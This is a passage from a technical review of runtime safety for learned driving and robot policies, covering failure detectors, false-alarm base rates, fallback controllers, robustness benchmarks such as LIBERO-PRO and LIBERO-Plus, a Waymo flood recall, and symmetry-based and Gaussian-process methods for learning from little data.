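Engineers can list some dangerous conditions in advance, and the system can measure these directly without having to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) did this for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They started from a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden by an object, and traced its causes in a fault tree, a diagram that joins causes with AND and OR. For example, if a failure needs both of two independent causes with probabilities of 10% and 20%, its probability is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If either cause is enough, its probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%.

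The researchers used the causes to set measurable limits on the operational design domain. Fog, for example, is divided into five classes, the worst with visibility below 60 metres, and speed into three, with boundaries at 31 and 60 km/h. They converted the fault tree into a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Other variables describe how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how much the object detector's outputs vary under Monte Carlo dropout, and how thorough the testing was. Experts supply the initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine them. As the car drives, the software enters the current weather, road and speed, and recalculates its confidence.

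A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the conditions matter. Suppose the object detector is reliable 98% of the time in clear weather and 80% of the time in heavy rain. Dropout produces widely varying answers in 10% of reliable cases and 60% of unreliable ones. If the answers vary widely in clear weather, the probability that the detector is reliable is

0.98 × 0.1 / (0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.6) = 0.89

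In heavy rain, the same variation gives

0.80 × 0.1 / (0.80 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.6) = 0.40

The car could reasonably continue in the first case and stop in the second, although dropout gave the same result in both.

The study demonstrates the method more than it tests it. The researchers ran the method in the CARLA driving simulator, where the confidence changed with the weather, but they did not measure how often low confidence preceded a missed pedestrian. The limits that a decision tree learned from simulation data also need checking, because two of the rules conflict as printed. In dim light, with the sun above a low angle, some fog and little rain, one rule places a car at 60 km/h outside the domain and the other places it inside. A monitor of listed conditions also gives no warning of hazards that are not on its list, such as a kangaroo on a clear day.

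### Failure detectors for learned robot policies

Robot arms fail often enough in the laboratory for researchers to test failure detectors directly. Most of this work concerns imitation learning, in which developers train a policy to reproduce recorded human demonstrations.

Sentinel needs only a small set of successful runs and a description of the task. Agia and colleagues tested it on policies for mobile robots that handle objects, in simulation and on real machines. It detected over 97% of failures, 18% more than either its consistency check or its vision-language model alone. The developer can limit false alarms from the consistency check. If the threshold is set for 5%, the check flags at most 5% of successful runs that resemble the calibration runs. This limit doesn't apply to runs in new conditions or to alarms from the vision-language model.

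*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also uses only successful runs. Its method, FAIL-Detect, computes a score at each step and compares it with a conformal threshold that changes during the task. The most dependable score came from a network that learns to turn ordinary observations into noise with a bell-shaped distribution. An observation that the network maps far from the centre of that distribution counts as unfamiliar.

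The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. For example, a detector that caught 80% of failures and wrongly flagged 28% of successes would have a balanced accuracy of 76%. These averages use the best score for each setting, so a developer who has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

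False alarms rose sharply when conditions changed. In one test, the robot started with a crumpled towel and a spatula that was not in the training data. In another, the towel was green instead of white or grey. With thresholds calibrated in ordinary conditions, most scores flagged most runs, sometimes including nearly all the successful ones. Thresholds calibrated in each new setting worked better, but they require successful runs in that setting. Xu and colleagues note that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been justified.

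Xu and colleagues also disagree with the Sentinel team about speed. Agia and colleagues describe STAC's computational overhead as negligible because a graphics processor can generate the plans in parallel. Xu and colleagues reproduced STAC with 256 plans per step and measured 1.45 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for their own score. In their simulations, STAC usually raised its alarm after the average successful run would have finished. They tested STAC without the vision-language model, so the result applies only to the fast half of Sentinel. Using fewer plans would reduce the delay but make STAC somewhat less reliable.

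Detectors of unfamiliar situations are a poor match for vision-language-action models because developers expect these models to attempt new tasks. *SAFE* (2025) therefore trains a small network on the robot model's internal features from successful and failed runs, labeled only by whether each run succeeded. The paper tests three robot models in simulation, with some tasks kept out of training. The table gives the percentage chance that the network scores a failed run higher than a successful one. Guessing would give 50.

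| Signal | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the chosen movements | 48 | 55 |
| Consistency of successive plans (STAC) | 63 | 65 |
| Density score from FAIL-Detect | 80 | 71 |
| Distance in feature space (cosine) | 81 | 74 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 81 | 78 |

The top two rows average over fewer models than the others, because not every method works with every model. The density and distance scores lost 7 to 9 points on new tasks, while SAFE lost 3. This supports the paper's argument that an unfamiliar task shouldn't count as a failure. SAFE led on average, but on one robot model, the variation among sampled movements separated failures from successes slightly better than SAFE did on new tasks (75 compared with 73). SAFE also needs recorded failures, which are expensive to collect if each one breaks something.

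None of these figures measures how many failures a robot could have prevented. Agia and colleagues count a failure as detected if the alarm comes at any point in the run, and Xu and colleagues measure how long after the start of the run the alarm comes, not how long before the failure. In two of Xu and colleagues' examples, the alarm came as the square slipped from the gripper and as both arms dropped a hammer. An alarm at that moment is still useful to a robot handling a towel, which can stop and try again, but it would be too late for a car.

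Several detectors from 2026 are designed to warn of failures earlier or with less computation. *ActProbe* (2026) predicts failures from two signals, the disagreement between successive plans and the size of the planned movements. The second could help detect a stalled robot, whose plans are consistent but contain only tiny movements. *ReAP* (2026) predicts the risk of an action rather than recognising failures once they are visible. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) and *Progress Probes P²* (2026) focus on efficient monitoring of vision-language-action models, while *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) focuses on finding signals of failure in the robot's trajectories.

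### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that works well on a failure-prone robot may be a nuisance in a reliable car. Suppose 1 trip in 1,000 fails, and a monitor catches 95% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of good trips. Out of 100,000 trips, 100 fail and 99,900 go well. The monitor raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so the share of correct alarms is

95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

or about 9%. On a robot that fails half its tasks, the same monitor would be right in 99% of its alarms. For half the alarms in the car to be correct, the monitor could flag only about 1 good trip in 1,050. A monitor with a balanced accuracy of 76%, split evenly between failures and successes, would be right in about 1 alarm in 300.

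The requirement is even stricter for a monitor that checks every observation separately. A 20-minute trip at ten checks per second has 12,000 checks. If errors were independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of trips would allow only one false alarm per 1.2 million checks. Errors on similar successive images cluster, so the actual limit is less strict, but a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary observations, like the one Sinha and colleagues used, would still be far too sensitive for deciding when to stop a car. Sentinel's consistency check, FAIL-Detect and SAFE avoid this problem by calibrating false alarms over whole runs.

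A slower second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it kept 89% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones, as GPT-4 did with the air taxi's anomalies, about 85 correct and 100 false alarms would remain, so 46% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the system would miss 15 failures in 100 instead of 5. This assumes that the second check does equally well on the scenes the first one flags, which may be optimistic because different detectors often make errors on the same scenes.

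### What happens after an alarm

When most alarms are false, the response should cause little disruption and be easy to reverse. Slowing down delays the trip by a few seconds and leaves more time for another look, but stopping in a live lane may cause a rear-end collision or block other traffic (the section on remote help discusses stopped vehicles further).

The Simplex architecture is a long-established design for switching to a safer controller. It pairs a complex, high-performance controller, such as a learned planner, with a simple one that engineers can verify mathematically. A small decision module lets the complex controller drive only while the simple one could still take over safely. Suppose the simple controller only brakes, and the car at dusk needs 18.75 metres to stop. The module must also allow 1.5 metres for one more decision cycle and 3 metres for error in the distance estimate,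 so it must switch before the car is within 23.25 metres of an obstacle.

This rule works even if nobody knows why the learned planner is wrong, or whether it is, but it needs a correct distance to the obstacle. If both controllers rely on perception software that misses a pedestrian, both drive towards her, so the simple controller is more useful with its own sensor, such as radar. It must also be free to act immediately. In the Tempe crash, the car travelled about 20 metres during the one-second hold on emergency braking.

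If the car can't continue its trip after braking, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, and the best one depends on where it is. A car on a quiet street can pull over within seconds, but one in a tunnel may have to drive on slowly to the exit. The system therefore needs a fallback plan before the alarm, because the car may pass the best exit while a slow check is still running.

Sinha and colleagues built this requirement into a drone's planner. In each cycle, the planner computes a normal route and a separate recovery route to each available landing area. All the recovery routes share an opening stretch, which lasts as long as the language model may take to respond. If the fast check finds an anomaly, the drone follows that stretch, usually slowing down, which keeps every landing area within reach until the response arrives. The drone then resumes its trip or commits to one of the areas.

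In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the area that the language model chose. A planner that kept recovery routes but ignored the model's response delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a route only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%. The guarantee covers the flight to the chosen area but not the choice, which the language model can get wrong. It also assumes that the delay stays below a set maximum, which was 1.5 seconds in the simulation. On the real drone, the faster of two language models took 3.1 seconds on average over the network, so the planner had to allow for longer delays. Sinha and colleagues leave open how the drone should choose a landing area if no answer arrives in time.

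## Why limited training data gives unreliable behaviour

Monitors and fallback plans limit the harm when a learned model goes wrong. The training data are usually part of the reason a model with a good test score can go wrong so often in use. The data may lack a kind of situation altogether, or include only the states that a skilled person reaches. Several rules may fit the data equally well, or the data may contain many examples from very few places.

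### Situations missing from the log

Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 logged encounters into kinds, such as "cyclist overtaking on the right" or "dog off its lead", and finds that 120 kinds appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next encounter will be of a kind not yet in the log:

kinds seen exactly once / encounters = 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

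This is because an encounter picked at random from the log has a 1.2% chance of being a kind not found among the other 9,999, since 120 of the 10,000 were the only example of their kind. The next encounter on the road has about the same chance of being new, so a trip with 50 encounters has a 1 − 0.988⁵⁰ = 45% chance of including at least one new kind.

Collecting more data lowers this figure slowly if rare kinds are numerous. If the log grew to 100,000 encounters and 700 kinds appeared once, the estimate would be 0.7%, and the same trip would still have a 30% chance of something new. (How many miles it takes to demonstrate that a car is safe is a separate question for a later section.)

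The percentage depends on how finely the developer sorts encounters into kinds. Splitting "dog off its lead" by breed would create more kinds seen only once and raise the estimate, even though nothing on the road had changed. New kinds are often harmless, like the forest-covered bus in the previous section. The calculation also assumes that future encounters come from the same conditions as the logged ones.

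### How small mistakes grow

A policy trained to imitate people can also fail because its own movements determine what it encounters next. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of a car 30 centimetres too close to the kerb. A policy that drifts there has little to imitate, so it may steer badly and drift further.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2010. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the situations that the demonstrator reaches. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, and let each step have a cost between 0 and 1. The policy's expected total cost then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

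*T*² × ε

One factor of *T* is there because a mistake can happen at any step. The other is there because the proof assumes nothing about the policy's behaviour after a mistake, so every remaining step may have the maximum cost.

A policy with a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step and no ability to recover loses an average of 4.9 steps in a 100-step task, counting the mistake and everything after it. In a 200-step task, it loses 18.8, almost four times as many. The formula's upper limits for these tasks are 10 and 40 steps.

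The growth is linear only if the robot can recover from its mistakes. If a mistake never sets the robot back more than five steps, and the 0.1% error rate holds in the situations the policy itself reaches, the expected loss is at most 0.5 steps in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one. An error rate measured in states the demonstrator visited doesn't show how often the policy will err in the states that follow a mistake, so developers also train policies on corrections (covered in the next section).

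*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested policies in such states by moving the robot arm's joints away from their usual starting angles in LIBERO, the simulated household tasks described earlier. The success rate of a policy called OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 37.2%, and that of another, π0, fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. These results make the pessimistic assumption in the proof look reasonable for these policies. However, because the researchers moved the arm themselves, the test doesn't measure how often a policy's own mistakes would take it that far.

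### Rules that fit the same data

Suppose a robot learns from 50 demonstrations to put a bowl on a plate, and in every demonstration the plate is 20 centimetres to the left of the bowl. "Carry the bowl to the plate" and "carry the bowl 20 centimetres left" both reproduce every demonstration. If someone moves the plate 20 centimetres to the right of the bowl, the second rule misses by 40 centimetres. Both rules would get a perfect score in a test with the original layout.

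Researchers call this problem underspecification because the data don't determine which of several rules the network will learn. A shortcut is a rule that works only because of a coincidence in the data. An ensemble won't reveal a shortcut that all its members have learned, just as it won't reveal the shared bias described earlier.

Entropy gives a way to look for possible shortcuts before training. Choosing among ten equally common tasks takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, point out that in most of LIBERO's training data the instruction alone identifies the task, and so does the layout of the scene. Each therefore supplies all 3.3 bits, and a network can fit the demonstrations without combining the two. (In one of the four task suites, all ten tasks share a scene, so only the instruction identifies the task.)

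More demonstrations of the same sort don't remove the ambiguity. The researchers trained a policy on 25% to 100% of the original data, keeping the number of training steps fixed. On every suite, its success rate with swapped objects or a changed task stayed at least 34 percentage points below its ordinary rate.

### Many examples from few places

A large dataset can also contain less information than its size suggests. Suppose a detector's error varies from street to street with a variance of 1, and from image to image within a street with a variance of 9. An estimate of its average error then has a variance of

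1 / (number of streets) + 9 / (number of images)

For 10,000 images from 10 streets, the formula gives a variance of 0.1 + 0.0009, or about 0.101. For 1,000 images from 500 streets, it gives 0.002 + 0.009 = 0.011, about a ninth as much, even though the collection is smaller. Adding another million images from the same ten streets would not bring the first variance below 0.1. The formula applies to estimating an average, but a network trained on those images has a similar problem, since it learns ten streets very well and learns very little about the others.

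Repetition can also make the Good-Turing estimate too low, because the estimate depends on how many kinds of encounter appear in the log only once. If a car passes the same odd roadworks on ten trips, the log contains ten examples of that kind, so it no longer counts as seen once. If every encounter is logged twice, the estimate is zero, however much the car has yet to encounter. A developer can reduce the error by counting each place or event once.

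LIBERO has this kind of repetition. It provides 50 demonstrations of each task, all in nearly the same layout, according to *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026). On a real robot arm, Chen, Hou and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations at 400 but changed how they were collected and used. Their method pairs demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements because the objects are in different places. Success at positions not seen in training rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 trials. Some of that gain may come from how training combines each pair, but in their simulations the varied data accounted for most of the improvement when objects swapped places.

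### LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO's standard test uses the training tasks with only slight changes in where the objects start, so a policy can score well by recalling what it did in training. Two groups published harder versions in October 2025.

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings, one at a time. A new task might ask for a different object, but it used only objects and actions that appeared in training. The table gives success rates for two models from the company Physical Intelligence on the suite of tasks about picking up objects, with 50 trials per task.

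| Change | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% |
| Objects' appearance | 94% | 98% |
| Wording | 90% | 96% |
| Surroundings | 29% | 73% |
| Positions | 0% | 17% |
| Task | 0% | 1% |

On another suite, π0.5 averaged 38% after objects moved, with success rates of 88% to 98% on three tasks and zero on at least five others. We would expect this split if the policy succeeds wherever a familiar movement still works, but the scores alone can't rule out that some tasks became harder.

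High scores on reworded instructions turned out to be weak evidence of understanding. In one test, the robot put the salad dressing in the basket when the instruction was reworded, but also when it was replaced with "xxx". When alphabet soup stood where the dressing had been, the robot picked up the soup.

Singh and Kanjilal report, however, that the near-zero scores on changed tasks depend on which instruction the policy received. When π0.5 correctly received the changed instruction, it succeeded in 26% of trials across the suites instead of 1%. Combined with its original position scores, that would put its average over both kinds of change at about 23%, compared with the published 11%. A fall from 98% to 26% is still severe, but it isn't the total collapse that Zhou and colleagues reported.

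Fei and colleagues tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives the success rates of five of them, in per cent.

| Model | Original | Camera | Arm's start | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
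| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Moving the camera or the arm lowered scores the most overall. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped a good deal. After the main camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% with a wrist camera (the version in the table) and 16.8% without one. The wrist camera stays close to the object and moves with the hand, so its view is much the same wherever the main camera is.

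The layout score combines adding objects to the table, which did little harm to several models, with moving the target object, which did a lot of harm. When the instruction was left blank, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on the object suite and got much worse only on the suite of longer tasks. When the instruction and the goal were changed to a different object in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often still went for the original object.

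The researchers also applied the changes in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each pair. The success rate was lower than if the two changes had acted independently. A developer who tests fog and a tilted camera separately could therefore overestimate how well a car handles both at once.

### Results for newer models

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen considerably. π0 succeeded in 53.6% of the changed tasks in 2025, while *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites 85.7% for π0.5 and 83.9% for VLANeXt. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, which scored 98.2% on the original tasks. Some of this progress may be specific to the test, since VLANeXt's developers chose its design by comparing scores on LIBERO-Plus. Success rates can also miss worse behaviour, such as a clumsier path to the same goal, which *Is Success All You Need?* set out to measure.

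The position and task changes of LIBERO-PRO remain harder. On those two, *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports 3.8% for X-VLA and 45.0% for its own model, based on 800 trials. RageVLA, a much smaller model from Singh and Kanjilal's company, averaged 55%. These are the developers' own results, and RageVLA's comes from a single training run.

Disturbances to the robot's sensors and controls also lower success rates sharply. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 93,800 trials of seven models with 22 disturbances, each at three strengths. The models' success rates fell from 79–97% without disturbances to 40–63% with them. π0.5 did best in both conditions, at 97.0% and 62.7%. On average, blocking part of the camera's view cut success rates to a third of normal, and delaying the models' commands cut them to just under half. Some disturbances affected certain models far more than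 others. For example, when the instruction contained distracting extra content, two models almost never succeeded, while the other five kept at least 60% of their usual success rate at the mildest strength.

### Memorisation or harder tests

A lower score on an altered test doesn't prove that a policy memorised its training data. Some alterations remove information that any robot would need, such as a clear view of the object. Others are large. In LIBERO-Plus, the camera could move to twice its usual distance or swing 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. A few of LIBERO-PRO's rearranged scenes start with objects colliding, so success there may be impossible.

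Under motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success rate at the mildest of three strengths and 2.2% at the strongest. Another model in LIBERO-MOR kept about 68% at all three, so the blurred images must have contained enough information to complete many of the tasks. Lost information alone therefore can't explain OpenVLA-OFT's collapse.

Training on varied examples gives stronger evidence that limited data makes behaviour unreliable. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful trajectories from altered scenes. Its success rate after camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Most tasks were therefore still feasible with the changed camera, and the policy had failed at them because its original training had not prepared it. The cause is less clear for changes to the arm's starting position, where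 the same training raised the success rate only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

Singh and Kanjilal went further by moving and rotating almost every object in the training demonstrations. They then tested whether RageVLA used the positions it perceived. Shuffling the list of object positions, while leaving the camera images correct, cut its success rate from 96.5% to 21.5%. A policy that only replayed old movements would have been unaffected. The model was weakest on some tasks with altered object appearance, the one factor the developers had not varied in training.

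The most direct evidence about memorisation comes from how robots fail. Chen, Hou and colleagues ran π0.5 in 381 altered trials and compared each movement with the demonstrations. In 69% of the trials, the robot carried out the original task, another task from training or a mixture of familiar tasks. It followed the changed requirement at least approximately in 27% and moved without a coherent pattern in 4%. GR00T-N1.7, a model from Nvidia, showed such familiar behaviour in 73% of its trials. These shares depend on which changes the researchers chose. When they left out two changes for which the old behaviour could still be correct, the share of familiar behaviour for π0.5 rose to 87%.

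The robots still adjusted their movements to the scene rather than replaying fixed paths. When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, π0.5 followed it. In nine trials, they swapped two objects and then also shifted the one now in the target's old place. Each time, the robot tracked the shifted object and picked it up instead of the target. The policy had memorised which part of the scene went with an instruction, but it still used its cameras to guide the hand. Failures like these can pass consistency checks such as STAC, described in the previous section, because the movements are smooth and familiar.

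### Waymo's flooded-road recall

Researchers using a simulator can change the training data and see whether a failure disappears, but after a failure on a public road, outsiders usually have only a short official description. On 20 April 2026, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept the car away, and Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*, which dates the event to 21 April.

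Waymo's safety board decided four days after the incident to recall 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo said the defect was that, on faster roads, the vehicles tended to slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain on the day of the incident. It added weather-related restrictions and altered its maps to keep cars away from fast roads with a higher risk of flooding. The company was still developing a permanent remedy when the Los Angeles Times published *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) in mid-May.

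The public record doesn't establish that missing training data caused this, although deep water on a fast road is rare. Waymo left the "Description of the cause" section of the recall report blank. By contrast, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), about cars that entered freeway construction zones, the company named two possible reasons: giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, and failing to recognise the zone.

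According to the flood report, the car detected the water and registered that it might be impassable, but still drove in. It may have estimated the depth badly because its training included few deep floods. But a camera may also be unable to distinguish 10 centimetres of muddy water from 60, however many floods the training data includes. Or the estimate may have been sound and the decision rule wrong. If the software gave a 30% probability that the water was impassable, and the planner stopped only above 50%, the car would have driven in even with perfectly calibrated perception. Its developers may also have set a higher threshold on fast roads, where a stopped car risks being hit from behind.

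The interim remedy doesn't show what caused the April failure, because keeping cars away from floods works whatever the cause. Lowering the threshold for stopping would also lead to some needless stops. In early May, a Waymo car in Austin stopped at water on the road and blocked traffic while human drivers in the next lane got through, according to witnesses cited by FOX 7 Austin. To identify the cause of the April failure, investigators would need the car's estimate of the water's depth, the confidence assigned to that estimate, the planner's rule for stopping and the number of comparable floods in the training data.

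## Learning reliable behaviour from small datasets

A developer can sometimes rule out a shortcut by changing how the robot's software represents the task. In the previous section's example, the plate was 20 centimetres to the left of the bowl in all 50 demonstrations. If the software records the bowl's final position relative to its starting position, the robot can fit the data by learning to move the bowl 20 centimetres left. If the software records the final position relative to the plate, every demonstration ends at the same point, just above the plate, and a robot that has learned only that point will go there wherever the plate is.

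Abstraction replaces raw observations with the few variables on which the right action depends. Suppose a robot handles an object that can appear in 10 positions, 8 orientations and 20 colours, against 50 backgrounds, which makes 80,000 combinations. If the right movement depends only on position and orientation, 80 cases remain. If the robot can also work out the movement for one orientation from the movement for another, 10 remain.

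The argument for learning from few examples has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The right action depends only on the chosen variables.
2. The robot can measure those variables reliably in the field.
3. One example therefore covers every case that has the same values.

The variables chosen to describe a task may leave out something that matters. Two mugs can look identical and stand in the same place, but a robot has to keep the full one level. If every demonstration used an empty mug, the missing variable can't be detected from the data. Even when the right variables are chosen, the robot may be unable to measure one of them, for example when the direction of a mug's handle matters but the handle is hidden from the camera.

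Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is narrower than it may seem. A demonstration with a mug 30 centimetres away covers mugs of any colour at that distance. For a mug at 60 centimetres, the system needs either another demonstration or a rule for adapting the first. The methods below differ mainly in the rule they use.

### Built-in symmetry

If a cup and saucer turn by 90 degrees on a table, the movement that puts the cup on the saucer turns by 90 degrees too. A policy with this property is called equivariant:

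policy(turned scene) = turned policy(scene)

For example, a 45-degree turn changes a movement of 10 centimetres to the right into one of 7.1 centimetres to the right and 7.1 centimetres forward. With eight built-in rotations, 45 degrees apart, ten demonstrations act like eighty. *Pix2Act* (2026) describes this as learning from "equivalence classes of demonstrations rather than isolated samples".

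Ordinary policies have to learn each orientation of an object from data. *Copper-Policy* (2026) describes a robot trained on 300 demonstrations of placing a banana. In an informal check outside the scored trials, some grasps that had failed worked after the banana was turned towards orientations in the demonstrations.

Developers can generate rotated examples artificially. *One Demo is Worth a Thousand Trajectories* (2026) reports a test with 20 synthetic versions of each of 50 demonstrations, in which the maximum rotation varied from 20 to 60 degrees. Success stopped improving at 50 degrees. Larger rotations add variety, but the software has to invent views that the original camera hardly recorded.

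Building the symmetry into the network instead removes the need for artificial examples, according to *EquiBot* (2024). *On-Robot Learning With Equivariant Models* (2022) showed that such networks could learn simple tasks from scratch on a physical robot within one or two hours. *EquiVLA* (2026) extends the idea to vision-language-action models. It runs each image through an existing vision network at eight rotations, turns the results back and averages them. A second network, built with the same rotational symmetry, then computes the movement. Average success rose from 78.1% to 92.6% on LIBERO, the simulated household tasks described earlier, and from 54% to 72% on five tasks with a real two-armed robot. Running the vision network eight times per image adds computation in real time.

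Multiplying the number of demonstrations by eight overstates how much built-in symmetry helps on ordinary tests. *SAVLA* (2026) compares a symmetric model with GR00T N1.5, an Nvidia model without built-in symmetry, after training on different shares of LIBERO's demonstrations.

| Share of demonstrations | GR00T N1.5 | SAVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.3% | 57.1% |
| 25% | 66.1% | 71.9% |
| 100% | 86.5% | 91.6% |

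With 10% of the data, SAVLA did worse than the ordinary model with 25%, so the symmetry helped less than having two and a half times as much data. The symmetry helped far more on rotated scenes. Averaged over 13 angles, SAVLA's success rate on one suite was 90.4%, compared with 41.5% for GR00T N1.5. Much of that gain came from turning each scene to a standard orientation before the policy processes it. Without this step, SAVLA scored 46.0%. On the suite of longer tasks, SAVLA was hardly better than the ordinary model (25.4% compared with 22.7%).

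More built-in rotations don't necessarily help. In an object-packing test with ten demonstrations, the best version of *Eq.Bot* (2025) succeeded in 58.2% of cases with four rotations and 57.6% with eight.

### When a table edge breaks the symmetry

A model that assumes rotational symmetry makes errors when something relevant to the task, such as a table edge, does not rotate with the objects. Suppose a robot can push a cup in eight directions. Seven pushes are harmless, but the eighth sends the cup over the table edge and incurs a penalty of 1. A model that treats all eight directions as equivalent must predict the same penalty for each. The prediction that minimises average squared error is 1/8 = 0.125, which leaves an error of 0.125 × 0.875 = 0.109 that more data cannot reduce. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) proves more generally that a symmetric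 model's error is at least the variance of the correct answers among cases it treats as equivalent.

The error can also spread. In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error from rewards and estimates the value of each action, the total future reward it can expect. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) treats a symmetric task as a simpler, abstract decision problem whose solution also solves the original. This works if rotating the situation and the action together changes neither the reward nor the probabilities of what happens next.

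If the reward is wrong by at most δ at some step, the value estimates can be wrong by up to

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one. In the table example, the model underestimates the cost of the dangerous push by 0.875. With a γ of 0.95, value estimates could be off by as much as 0.875 / 0.05 = 17.5, including those for actions far from the edge, because each estimate builds on estimates for later steps. This is a worst case, and the formula has a further term for wrong predictions of movement.

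Chang and colleagues detect broken symmetry by training two predictors of what happens next, one symmetric and one unconstrained. Where the two disagree unusually strongly, the robot switches to a policy without the symmetry. This method outperformed strictly symmetric policies on navigation, walking and object-handling benchmarks. However, the unconstrained predictor can reveal a table edge only after training on experience near one, so detection requires some of the data that symmetry was supposed to make unnecessary.

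Software can also learn the symmetry instead of assuming it. *MIRROR* (2026) uses recorded robot data to learn how a rotation changes the image and the action. On a real robot, the resulting policy succeeded in 57 of 80 trials over four tasks. Success ranged from 9 of 20 trials for dropping a cube to 19 of 20 for closing a drawer.

### Known physics plus a learned correction

Engineers can often calculate most of a machine's behaviour without training data. For a drone, they know the mass, gravity and approximate thrust, so the software has to learn only the difference between the calculated force and the measured one. A Gaussian process is a standard way to learn such a correction, because it gives both an estimate and a variance. The key choice is the kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *x*′) that specifies how strongly the corrections at two inputs are related. For a new input *x*, the formulas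 are

mean = **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**y**

variance = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**k**

Here **y** lists the measured corrections, **K** holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, **k** holds those between the new input and each training input, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and **I** is the identity matrix.

Suppose the only measurement shows an extra force of 2 newtons at 5 metres per second, with a noise variance of 1. Before this measurement, the engineer expected corrections with a mean of zero and a variance of 4, and chose the kernel 4 × exp(−(*x* − *x*′)² / 8).

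| Speed | Estimated correction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.60 N | 0.89 N |
| 7 m/s | 0.97 N | 1.68 N |
| 11 m/s | 0.02 N | 2.00 N |

At 5 metres per second, the calculation is the same as in the earlier Kalman filter example. At 11 metres per second, the measurement has almost no influence, so the software relies on the physics and reports its original uncertainty. In place of the missing data, the software assumes that similar speeds need similar corrections.

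The variance formula does not include **y**, so if the wind picks up, the stated standard deviation is still 0.89 even though the correction at 5 metres per second may be wrong by several newtons. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) make a related criticism of an earlier drone controller, whose Gaussian processes learned the aerodynamics in advance and could not adapt to changing wind. Exact Gaussian processes also need much more computation and memory as the data grow. With 36,000 measurements, **K** has 1.3 billion entries and takes up about 10 gigabytes, though approximations exist.

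### Neural-Fly: adjusting twelve numbers in the air

O'Connell and colleagues assume that all winds act on a drone through the same few aerodynamic effects, in different amounts. Their model is

extra force ≈ φ(motion) × *a*(wind)

where φ is a set of features computed by a neural network and *a* is a list of 12 coefficients. The network learns φ before the flight, and the drone adjusts only *a* in the air. One force reading has three components, so in principle four suitable readings could determine all 12 coefficients. Noise makes more readings necessary, but far fewer than it would take to retrain a network.

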